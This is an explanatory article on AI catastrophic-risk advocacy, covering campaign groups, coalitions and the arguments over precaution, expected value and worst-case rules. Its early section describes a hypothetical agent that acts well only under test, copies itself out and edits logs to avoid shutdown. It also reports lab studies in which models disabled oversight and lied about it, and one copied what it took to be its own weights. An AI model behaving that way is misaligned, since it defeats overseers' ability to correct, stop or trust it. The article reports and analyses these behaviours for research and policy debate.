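# Precaution, campaign strategy and coalitions in AI risk advocacy

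## Who campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and what do they fear?

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and voters to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Advocates include computer scientists, philosophers, lobbyists, street protesters, and some staff and chief executives of the companies that build the technology. A small circle of specialists started the effort in the 1990s and 2000s. It reached a wide public in 2023, and by 2026 advocates were funding election campaigns and holding rallies in the United States and Britain. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and whether the remedy is regulation or a complete halt.

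Campaigners focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each.

### What advocates fear

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that used AI to make revolt permanently impossible might kill far fewer people and still be an existential disaster, because nobody could undo it.

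Advocates worry about two main routes to such an outcome, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose. For example, someone with no laboratory training who wanted to release a dangerous virus would once have needed an expert to plan the work and explain why each attempt failed. A capable model might take the expert's place. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, warned of AI-designed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, as Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The experts found it difficult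 to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would still stop such a person.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. In one possible scenario, a company puts an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, in charge of its cloud computing, with permission to run code and open accounts. Training has left the agent with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. Nobody notices, because the agent behaves as intended whenever its inputs look like a test. A shutdown would get in the way of its goal, so the agent copies itself to servers elsewhere and edits the logs. When engineers find out and switch off the original, the copies keep running, and by then hospitals and power companies depend on the systems those copies manage.

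Nothing in this story requires the software to be conscious or to hate anyone. Bengio and colleagues split the risk into three parts: whether a system has the necessary capabilities, whether it tends to use them against people's intentions, and whether its operators give it the access and permissions to do damage. Researchers have seen pieces of the first two in laboratories:

- One team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and its training scores gave no sign of this.
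- Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so.
- In one study a model copied files to a new server after the researchers had presented those files as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

These were staged settings, and the models often failed in basic ways. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems could not yet pose a loss-of-control risk, mainly because agents lost track of longer tasks. They also noted that the length of task an agent could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements quickly go out of date, and companies have since released far more capable models. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic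 General-Purpose AI* (2026), graded the published experiments by how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. The reviewers rated the case for loss of control as weakly plausible, which they attributed to the immaturity of the tests, and warned readers not to take the rating as a finding that the risk is low.

Uncertainty is the main difficulty for everyone in this debate, because the feared catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases to count or test remedies on. Waiting for proof might mean acting too late, while acting early might lock in rules that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

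*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, usable definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found none, although California's Senate Bill 53 already lists it among the incidents that frontier developers must report. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Even under this strict definition, loss of control does not have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the definition, allows for outcomes of varying severity, including a world where people survive but have little say in how it runs.

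The prospect of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, underlies both routes. Superintelligence would make misuse worse, but advocates fear it mostly because of the control problem. Martin Kaste, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, described that problem by asking, if companies build something smarter than people, "how would they keep it on our side?"

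### From specialist writing to public campaigning

The first people to worry about superintelligence had originally wanted it. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces their history to the Extropians, a 1990s internet mailing list whose members looked forward to a technological leap beyond human limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager, wrote around 1998 that reaching that point as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was working on how to make a superintelligence benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first major investor. He has since become the best-known advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence.

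Another member of the list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the worry its standard academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. A superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal would therefore be dangerous by default. The book found readers among technologists and philanthropists, and some of them had money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz mainly funds, made advanced AI an official focus in 2016 and has since moved more than $530 million to the cause by Justen's figures. It now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. (It also funds Justen's employer, as he discloses.)

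Public campaigning began within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules requiring systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people.

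Fortune (2023) reported about 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000. Some early names were false, which the Future of Life Institute (2023) blamed on people who added them maliciously before it had a proper check in place. More importantly, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out. No laboratory announced a pause. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that six months was far too little and that governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

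On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also records that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The list of signatories on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* page extends well beyond computer science and includes Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and a US congressman.

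The one-sentence statement drew executives who had not signed the pause letter because it required nothing of them, whereas the pause would have stopped their work for half a year. The statement was meant to let people say publicly that they took the risk of extinction seriously and see how many others did. It was therefore strong evidence of what experts feared in 2023 but almost no evidence of what they wanted done.

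Campaigners have since turned to books, street protests and elections. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and NPR (2025) covered its argument for a general audience. A month later the Future of Life Institute launched a further statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In October 2026 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide action for a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

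### Who does what

Some of the oldest organisations do both research and advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, spent two decades on the theory of aligning AI, or making its goals match human values. It now argues mainly that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has solved that problem. The Center for AI Safety says it works through research, field-building and advocacy. It issues public statements and produces benchmarks, including one that tracks how much paid computer work AI agents can finish. The Future of Life Institute, which describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, specialises in open letters.

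Some groups lobby legislators directly. ControlAI, based in London, briefs members of Parliament about superintelligence. In the United States, Encode campaigns for state and federal laws. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020, and from early on it has linked future dangers to harms that young people already face.

Protest groups try to show politicians that ordinary people care. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma became worried after reading Bostrom, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems and an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. Its first action brought a handful of people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it held protests in thirteen countries. Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets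 Downing Street Over AI* that about 1,000 people came to one of its rallies on 21 November 2026. Turnout has grown but is still tiny by the standards of climate marches. Stop AI, from the San Francisco Bay Area, goes further. It wants a permanent ban on AI that matches people in every area, and its members have gone to jail for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Electoral groups are the newest campaigners. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, formed Public First Action in 2025 to support candidates who favour AI regulation. They did so in response to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that spends to promote faster development and lighter rules. Public First Action wants more transparency from frontier companies and limits on exports of advanced chips, and it opposes preemption, in which a federal law overrides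 state laws on the same subject. None of these policies would pause AI development. By October 2026 the group had spent more than $24 million on that year's elections, about half of it on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat.

Some of the people who warn about catastrophic AI risk also build the technology. Anthropic, for example, gave Public First Action $20 million, and later explained that none of it could be spent on election advertisements. Seven senior employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Justen describes how advocates have split over the company ever since. Its defenders say that only a company building the most advanced AI can do the necessary safety research, shame its rivals into better practice and warn credibly of the danger. Its critics, many of them close to Yudkowsky, see one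 more firm racing to build what it says it fears. Money complicates the argument, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic as well as the largest funder of AI safety work.

Warnings also come from lower-ranking employees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news outlet Axios, Madison Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of the two companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. But they have used the models, and a public warning like this has no obvious commercial benefit for their employers.

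### The other camps

Advocates who fear catastrophe are one of several groups in the debate over AI. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divided the field into people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing, and people with business or national security interests. That division is now too simple. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides.

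Critics focused on present harms look at damage AI already does or is starting to do, such as discrimination, job loss, harm to children and pollution from data centres. This camp grew out of research in the mid-2010s that exposed racial bias in facial recognition and in software for sentencing criminals. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied such bias at Google until the company forced her out in 2020. Many in the camp resent the attention given to extinction, although Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that it is a caricature to describe the two sides as hostile tribes. Pull The Plug, a British protest group in this camp, marched through London with the climate campaigners Extinction Rebellion on 5 December 2026 to protest about copyright, surveillance, misinformation and the environment.

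Populists on the left and right see AI as a transfer of power to a few rich companies. On the American right, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names Senator Josh Hawley among those who worry about displaced workers, an unaccountable elite, and the effects on children and families. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, shares these worries. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders makes a similar case about workers and billionaires. The writer Jasmine Sun told Qureshi (2026) in June that populist anger about AI had so far led mostly to protests and votes against data centres, with a few outbreaks of violence.

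A smaller group rejects the premise of catastrophic AI risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the world as electricity did, gradually and under human direction. They have influenced the debate a good deal but have not built an organisation around the idea.

Industry advocates of rapid AI development are the most direct opponents of the campaigns described below. Some call themselves effective accelerationists; others belong to what Justen calls the Tech Right, whose leading figure in government is David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. They argue that large companies use talk of safety to win rules that shut out smaller rivals, that regulation gives the state dangerous powers, and that every year of delay means deaths that AI-driven medicine would have prevented. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's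 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists the ideas he blames for such delay, including, as the British magazine Prospect noted, the precautionary principle. This is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm.

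## What justifies acting before a risk is certain?

Andreessen criticised the precautionary principle, but advocates have other reasons for acting early. Some multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Others say that governments should guard against the worst outcome when nobody knows the probabilities, or that repeated small chances of an irreversible loss eventually make it almost certain. These arguments rest on different premises and don't all support the same policies, so a person can reject the precautionary principle outright and still favour strict rules for AI.

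### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. On this approach a protective measure is worth taking if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits that people give up. The disaster doesn't have to be likely. Households buy smoke alarms on roughly this reasoning, although most houses never burn down.

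Suppose a testing rule for frontier models would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, say from 2 percent to 1.99 percent. With 8 billion people alive, the rule would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. That number is an average over possible futures in which either everybody dies or nobody does. Across 10,000 worlds like ours, the rule would save one whole population on average.

Comparing this with a cost in money requires putting a price on the lives. American agencies typically value a prevented death at $10 million or more. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which is far lower per life, at about $75,000 for each person now alive. Phillips-Robins (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, that many other estimates are much higher.

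| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths avoided | Value at $10 million a life | Value at Posner's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | $80 billion | $600 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion | $6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $8 trillion | $60 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $80 trillion | $600 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $800 trillion | $6 trillion |

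If the rule costs $100 billion, it fails on both valuations at a probability of 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000, it passes easily at $10 million a life but fails at Posner's minimum. At 1 in 100, it passes easily on both, although the higher figure is then several years of world output, which nobody could spend.

So the verdict depends heavily on Δp, which nobody can measure directly. It is also easy to confuse Δp with the total risk. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent and a law leaves it at 10 percent, the law is worth nothing, however frightening the 10 percent is. Surveys in which experts estimate the danger therefore supply only part of the case for any particular law. (Whether such estimates deserve trust is a separate dispute, and so is the number of lives that delay itself would cost, which belongs in C.)

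Dividing both sides of the formula by L gives Δp > C/L. The larger the loss, the smaller the reduction in probability that justifies a given expense. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) turned this idea into a slogan in *Big bang, low bar*. He was responding to an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price compared their attitude with that of NASA managers before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the booster rockets' seals fail. They aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA's own engineers estimated that the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

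Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that might threaten humanity. He also argued that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. Criminal courts do something similar when they put the burden on the prosecution. The argument is persuasive for studying AI risk, which is cheap. It is weaker for halting an industry, because that is expensive and the threshold for acting, C/L, rises with the cost.

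Expected value is hard to apply when probabilities are very small. Phillips-Robins imagines an official who can fund either an air pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives, or research with a tiny chance of preventing a bioweapon from killing everyone. If extinction is bad enough, the research has the higher expected value at almost any probability above zero. By the same logic, regulators might have had to ban particle accelerators, because some scientists had suggested a tiny chance that one could create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the planet. Philosophers call this problem, in which anyone who describes a large enough catastrophe can dictate policy, Pascal's mugging.

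Ignoring small probabilities altogether also creates problems. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is better than the certainty of saving one. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. After enough of these steps, the chance of success is tiny, even though each step seemed like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final option has to explain which step was a mistake.

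Phillips-Robins answers that extravagant claims deserve less belief. If someone claims that a policy will save billions of lives, the analysis is more likely to be wrong than the policy is to be that good, so the probability that the claim is true may fall faster than the claimed benefit grows. Price replies that AI is different because the probabilities of disaster claimed for it are "very far from tiny". He is right about the total risk that experts report. But a single law or donation might change that total by one part in a billion, and the decision to support it would then depend on a tiny probability of a huge benefit.

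### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle can justify acting before a risk is certain without multiplying the probability of harm by its size. The principle emerged in the 1980s from environmental policy, where governments that waited for proof of harm had sometimes found that the damage was permanent. It has several versions, and the differences between them matter a good deal for AI.

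The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much.

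Some environmentalists wanted a stronger rule. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scholars, activists, scientists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), requires precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) later set out how officials should apply the principle, partly to stop governments from using it as an excuse to protect their own industries.

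| | United Nations (Rio) | SEHN (Wingspread) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Threats of harm, with no minimum severity | A potentially dangerous effect that scientists have identified but whose risk they can't determine with enough certainty |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity | On the producer for products that need approval before sale; otherwise case by case |
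| Regard for cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned, though decision-makers must examine alternatives, including no action | Officials compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, but health takes precedence over economic considerations |

Under the Wingspread version, it is easy to justify a rule that bars a company from training a larger model until it shows that the model will be safe, since a threat of harm is enough and the company has to prove its case. The 2023 pause letter, which demanded systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", is close to this position. Under the Rio version, the rule would also have to be a cost-effective way to reduce the danger. The Commission would want a scientific evaluation first, then a measure in proportion to the chosen level of protection, and then regular reviews as evidence came in. It accepted that a total ban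 is sometimes the only possible response and that it is sometimes right to do nothing.

Some producers already have to prove that their products are safe. In Europe, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's summary of the policy. Advocates who want AI companies to prove safety are in effect asking governments to treat frontier models like medicines. However, a drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers without endangering everyone else, and nobody has an equivalent trial for superintelligence.

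Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction. They point out that many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle and that it has spread into public health, and they take this as evidence that it is now a general principle of international law. States must also protect the right to life, including from threats that are still uncertain. Human rights law binds states and not companies, so states have to meet this duty by regulating the companies. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when speaking to climate negotiators in 1991 about waiting for conclusive proof.

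Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that much of their argument is open to challenge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in question. Druzin and colleagues would still put the burden on AI developers, who hold most of the relevant information, but they concede that reversing it does not yet have enough international support. Even if the duty exists, it is unclear how much regulation would satisfy it. Druzin also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI.

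### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strong versions of the principle, he argued, forbid every option, because they rule out any choice that threatens harm. Applied to AI, they would forbid building it, because it might cause a catastrophe, and also forbid banning it, because it might cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions. They would also rule out regulation, which slows useful research, and doing nothing, which leaves the public exposed. Phillips-Robins finds the same problem in research on new pathogens, which could help to stop the next pandemic or could start it.

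Sunstein also argues that supporters of the principle don't feel paralysed because they see only some of the risks. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful*, a page from the University of Texas, sets out his view in the context of AI. People wrongly assume that natural things are safer than new technology, and they hate losses more than they enjoy gains. They therefore notice the dangers of a technology more than the benefits that regulation would prevent.

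This objection seriously damages the Wingspread version, taken literally, but barely affects the Rio version, which doesn't require avoiding every threat. Defenders of stronger precaution usually reply by narrowing the kinds of harm that trigger it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply it only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Critics had objected that by this logic nobody could ever cross the road. Taleb and his colleagues answered that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else.

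With that limit in place, a lost medical benefit no longer cancels out a risk of extinction, so precaution can guide a decision. But the reply succeeds only if regulation carries no comparable danger, and opponents of a pause dispute that.

Taleb and colleagues add that removing a dangerous activity is usually safer than adding an intervention to counter it, because interventions have unforeseen side effects. For AI, this would favour not building a risky model over building a second system to control it. This advice is less useful to a government that expects a rival to build the model anyway.

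### Rules for worst cases

Sunstein proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under it, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way of getting it. Druzin and colleagues think this principle justifies regulating AI now, without conclusive evidence of the danger, and they use it to answer opponents of AI regulation who cite Sunstein as an ally.

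Maximin is a precautionary rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies it to AI. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise figures for the risks. He argues that when a technology brings a nontrivial chance of catastrophe, they should choose the policy with the best worst case, and for AI he thinks that means regulating now. He called California's SB 1047, a bill setting basic safety requirements for frontier developers, "a small step in the right direction". The state's governor vetoed it two weeks later.

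Maximin is hopeless as a rule for everyday decisions. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug because of that small chance.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used three conditions from John Rawls to explain when the precautionary principle is reasonable. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must include possible outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which rules out invented disasters.

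Extinction is plainly unacceptable. People disagree about how realistic the risk is, but laboratory results on loss of control and the seniority of the researchers who signed the 2023 statement give it much more support than the strangelet scenario ever had.

The condition about probabilities is harder to judge. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations where people can't assign probabilities, and in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* Sunstein includes AI among the areas where it may arise. Tokson's argument needs AI to be such a case. Yet he also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. If officials trust that figure, they can use the expected value formula and don't need maximin, but if they distrust it, they can't use it to show that the danger is large. Tokson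 treats the figure as a best guess, good enough to show that the threat deserves a response but not to measure it. That seems a fair use of a survey, though it leaves unclear how rough an estimate must be before maximin applies.

Of Gardiner's conditions, AI fits the one about gains least well, because some people, such as patients with incurable diseases, care a great deal about what advanced AI might achieve. How far the condition fails depends on the policy. Delaying a model by three months for a safety test would sacrifice little, while permanently banning superintelligence would mean losing all the good it might have brought. The conditions therefore support modest restrictions much more readily than permanent ones.

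Maximin also has a flaw that his conditions don't fix. No law can make extinction impossible, because a secret laboratory or another country might still build the dangerous system. The worst outcome is therefore the same with or without regulation, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics. Supporters can reply that regulation makes the worst outcome less likely, but then they are comparing probabilities again.

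Some philosophers doubt that any single rule captures precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, proposes that a handful of practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about being careful.

### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues start from a different mistake, which is to judge each danger as if it were the only one. A gambler who loses part of his money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't play again. They call the second outcome ruin, and extinction is the extreme case. If each exposure to a danger has a probability p of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

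1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 1 percent after 100 exposures, 9.5 percent after 1,000 and 63 percent after 10,000. If each carries a 1 in 100 chance, the total passes 50 percent at the 69th exposure. If every new generation of frontier models carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, the total risk over ten generations would be 9.6 percent.

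Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Ruin is permanent, so they count its harm as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of infinite harm. They also argue that doubts about scientific models call for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes in both directions more likely, and after ruin nobody is left to enjoy the good ones. By that reasoning, scepticism about AI forecasts should make people more careful.

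The formula is correct, but it produces near-certainty only if the risk stays roughly constant and the exposures never stop. If developers learned enough to halve the risk with each generation, starting from 1 percent, the total would always stay below 2 percent. Many advocates instead expect the risk per model to grow as models become more capable, and the formula can't show whether it will rise or fall.

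The weaker premise is that the harm is infinite. Phillips-Robins finds it implausible, since people accept small risks of death for other things they value. It also makes it impossible to compare policies sensibly. A policy that leaves a 1 percent chance of extinction would have the same infinite expected harm as one that leaves a 50 percent chance, although everyone would choose the first.

Another question is which risks are genuine. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops but left small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because its accidents stay local. Farmers have since kept growing modified crops without a global disaster. That would not reassure Taleb and colleagues, because surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe. They are right about that, but it means that experience can hardly ever count against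 a claim of ruin. The argument seems to fit AI better than crops, because software copies itself across the world in seconds, every copy has the same flaws, and a superintelligent system might prevent people from undoing the damage.

The precautionary principle is also hard to apply to small risks that add up. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes this problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on a paper about the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Each decision to release a slightly better model adds very little danger and brings real benefits, so it never reaches the threshold at which precaution applies, even though the decisions together might far exceed it. In the example above, a regulator who approves 1,000 models one at a time sees a 0.01 percent risk each time, while one who considers them all together sees a 9.5 percent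 risk. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the models separately or together. Given the record on climate change, Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view.

If governments wait until a risk is certain, they may not act until an accident frightens them. Vredenburgh thinks they shouldn't rely on this. The accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban but not so bad that it killed everyone, and a regulator who deliberately allowed one would be using its victims merely as a means. Some dangers may also give no early warning. Banks ran down their reserves for years before the financial crisis, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point.

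### Benefit-cost analysis instead

Phillips-Robins would drop precaution altogether and have American agencies weigh extreme risks by quantified benefit-cost analysis, the official form of the expected value approach. He still supports action, and proposes both an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field and new guidance on such risks in Circular A-4, the government's manual for analysing regulations.

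Phillips-Robins argues first that nobody can avoid using probabilities. An official who decides to do nothing about AI is betting that no action is needed. He draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they had assigned a probability to every possible event. New Yorkers may insist that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, which they surely wouldn't do if they thought the chance was more than negligible.

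Sceptics reply that such numbers are worthless. The philosopher Jon Elster asked whether anybody would act on a political scientist's estimate of the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins answers that rules of thumb like the precautionary principle are subject to the same human biases, and that bad estimates should be replaced with better ones. But the subway example doesn't fully support his case, because it shows only that passengers think an attack is very unlikely, not whether they put the chance at one in a million or one in a billion. For a $100 billion AI rule, a difference of that size can change whether the rule is justified.

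His other main argument is more convincing. Even someone who accepts the precautionary principle has to decide which precautions to take and how much to spend on them, and the principle offers little guidance beyond "Do something!" For example, advocates of a pause have to explain why they prefer it to mandatory testing or a permanent ban, which requires comparing how much danger each policy would remove and what people would give up for it.

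Phillips-Robins doesn't fully trust the numbers either. Many catastrophic risks have fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. The worst few pandemics, for example, account for most pandemic deaths. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with fat enough tails and standard assumptions about how people value wealth, the expected loss from climate change becomes infinite, so society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Analysts can avoid this result by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but then the answer depends on where they set the cap.

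So whenever a calculation relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he would also require the agency to explain in words why the measure should work. An agency that wanted safety tests for frontier models would have to estimate how far the tests reduce the risk and also describe how a test could catch a dangerous model before its release.

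## How much evidence should a restriction need?

An agency that wants to estimate how far a safety test lowers the risk of extinction needs some idea of how large the risk is to begin with. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a figure good enough to use, though they don't claim that the risk is zero. Part of their argument concerns legitimacy. A democratic government that limits people's freedom has to explain why, and it can't do so with a number that even the forecaster can't explain. They therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, whereas Price put more of it on those who dismiss the danger.

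### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters can defend a probability by pointing to similar cases in the past, by deriving it from a theory, or by showing that their earlier forecasts were good. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20 percent. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

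Theory works well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable laws describe technological progress or politics. Some researchers have tried to predict when machines will match people by counting the computations in a human brain, but the count is uncertain, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of those machines.

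That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with training and skill in predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
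|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

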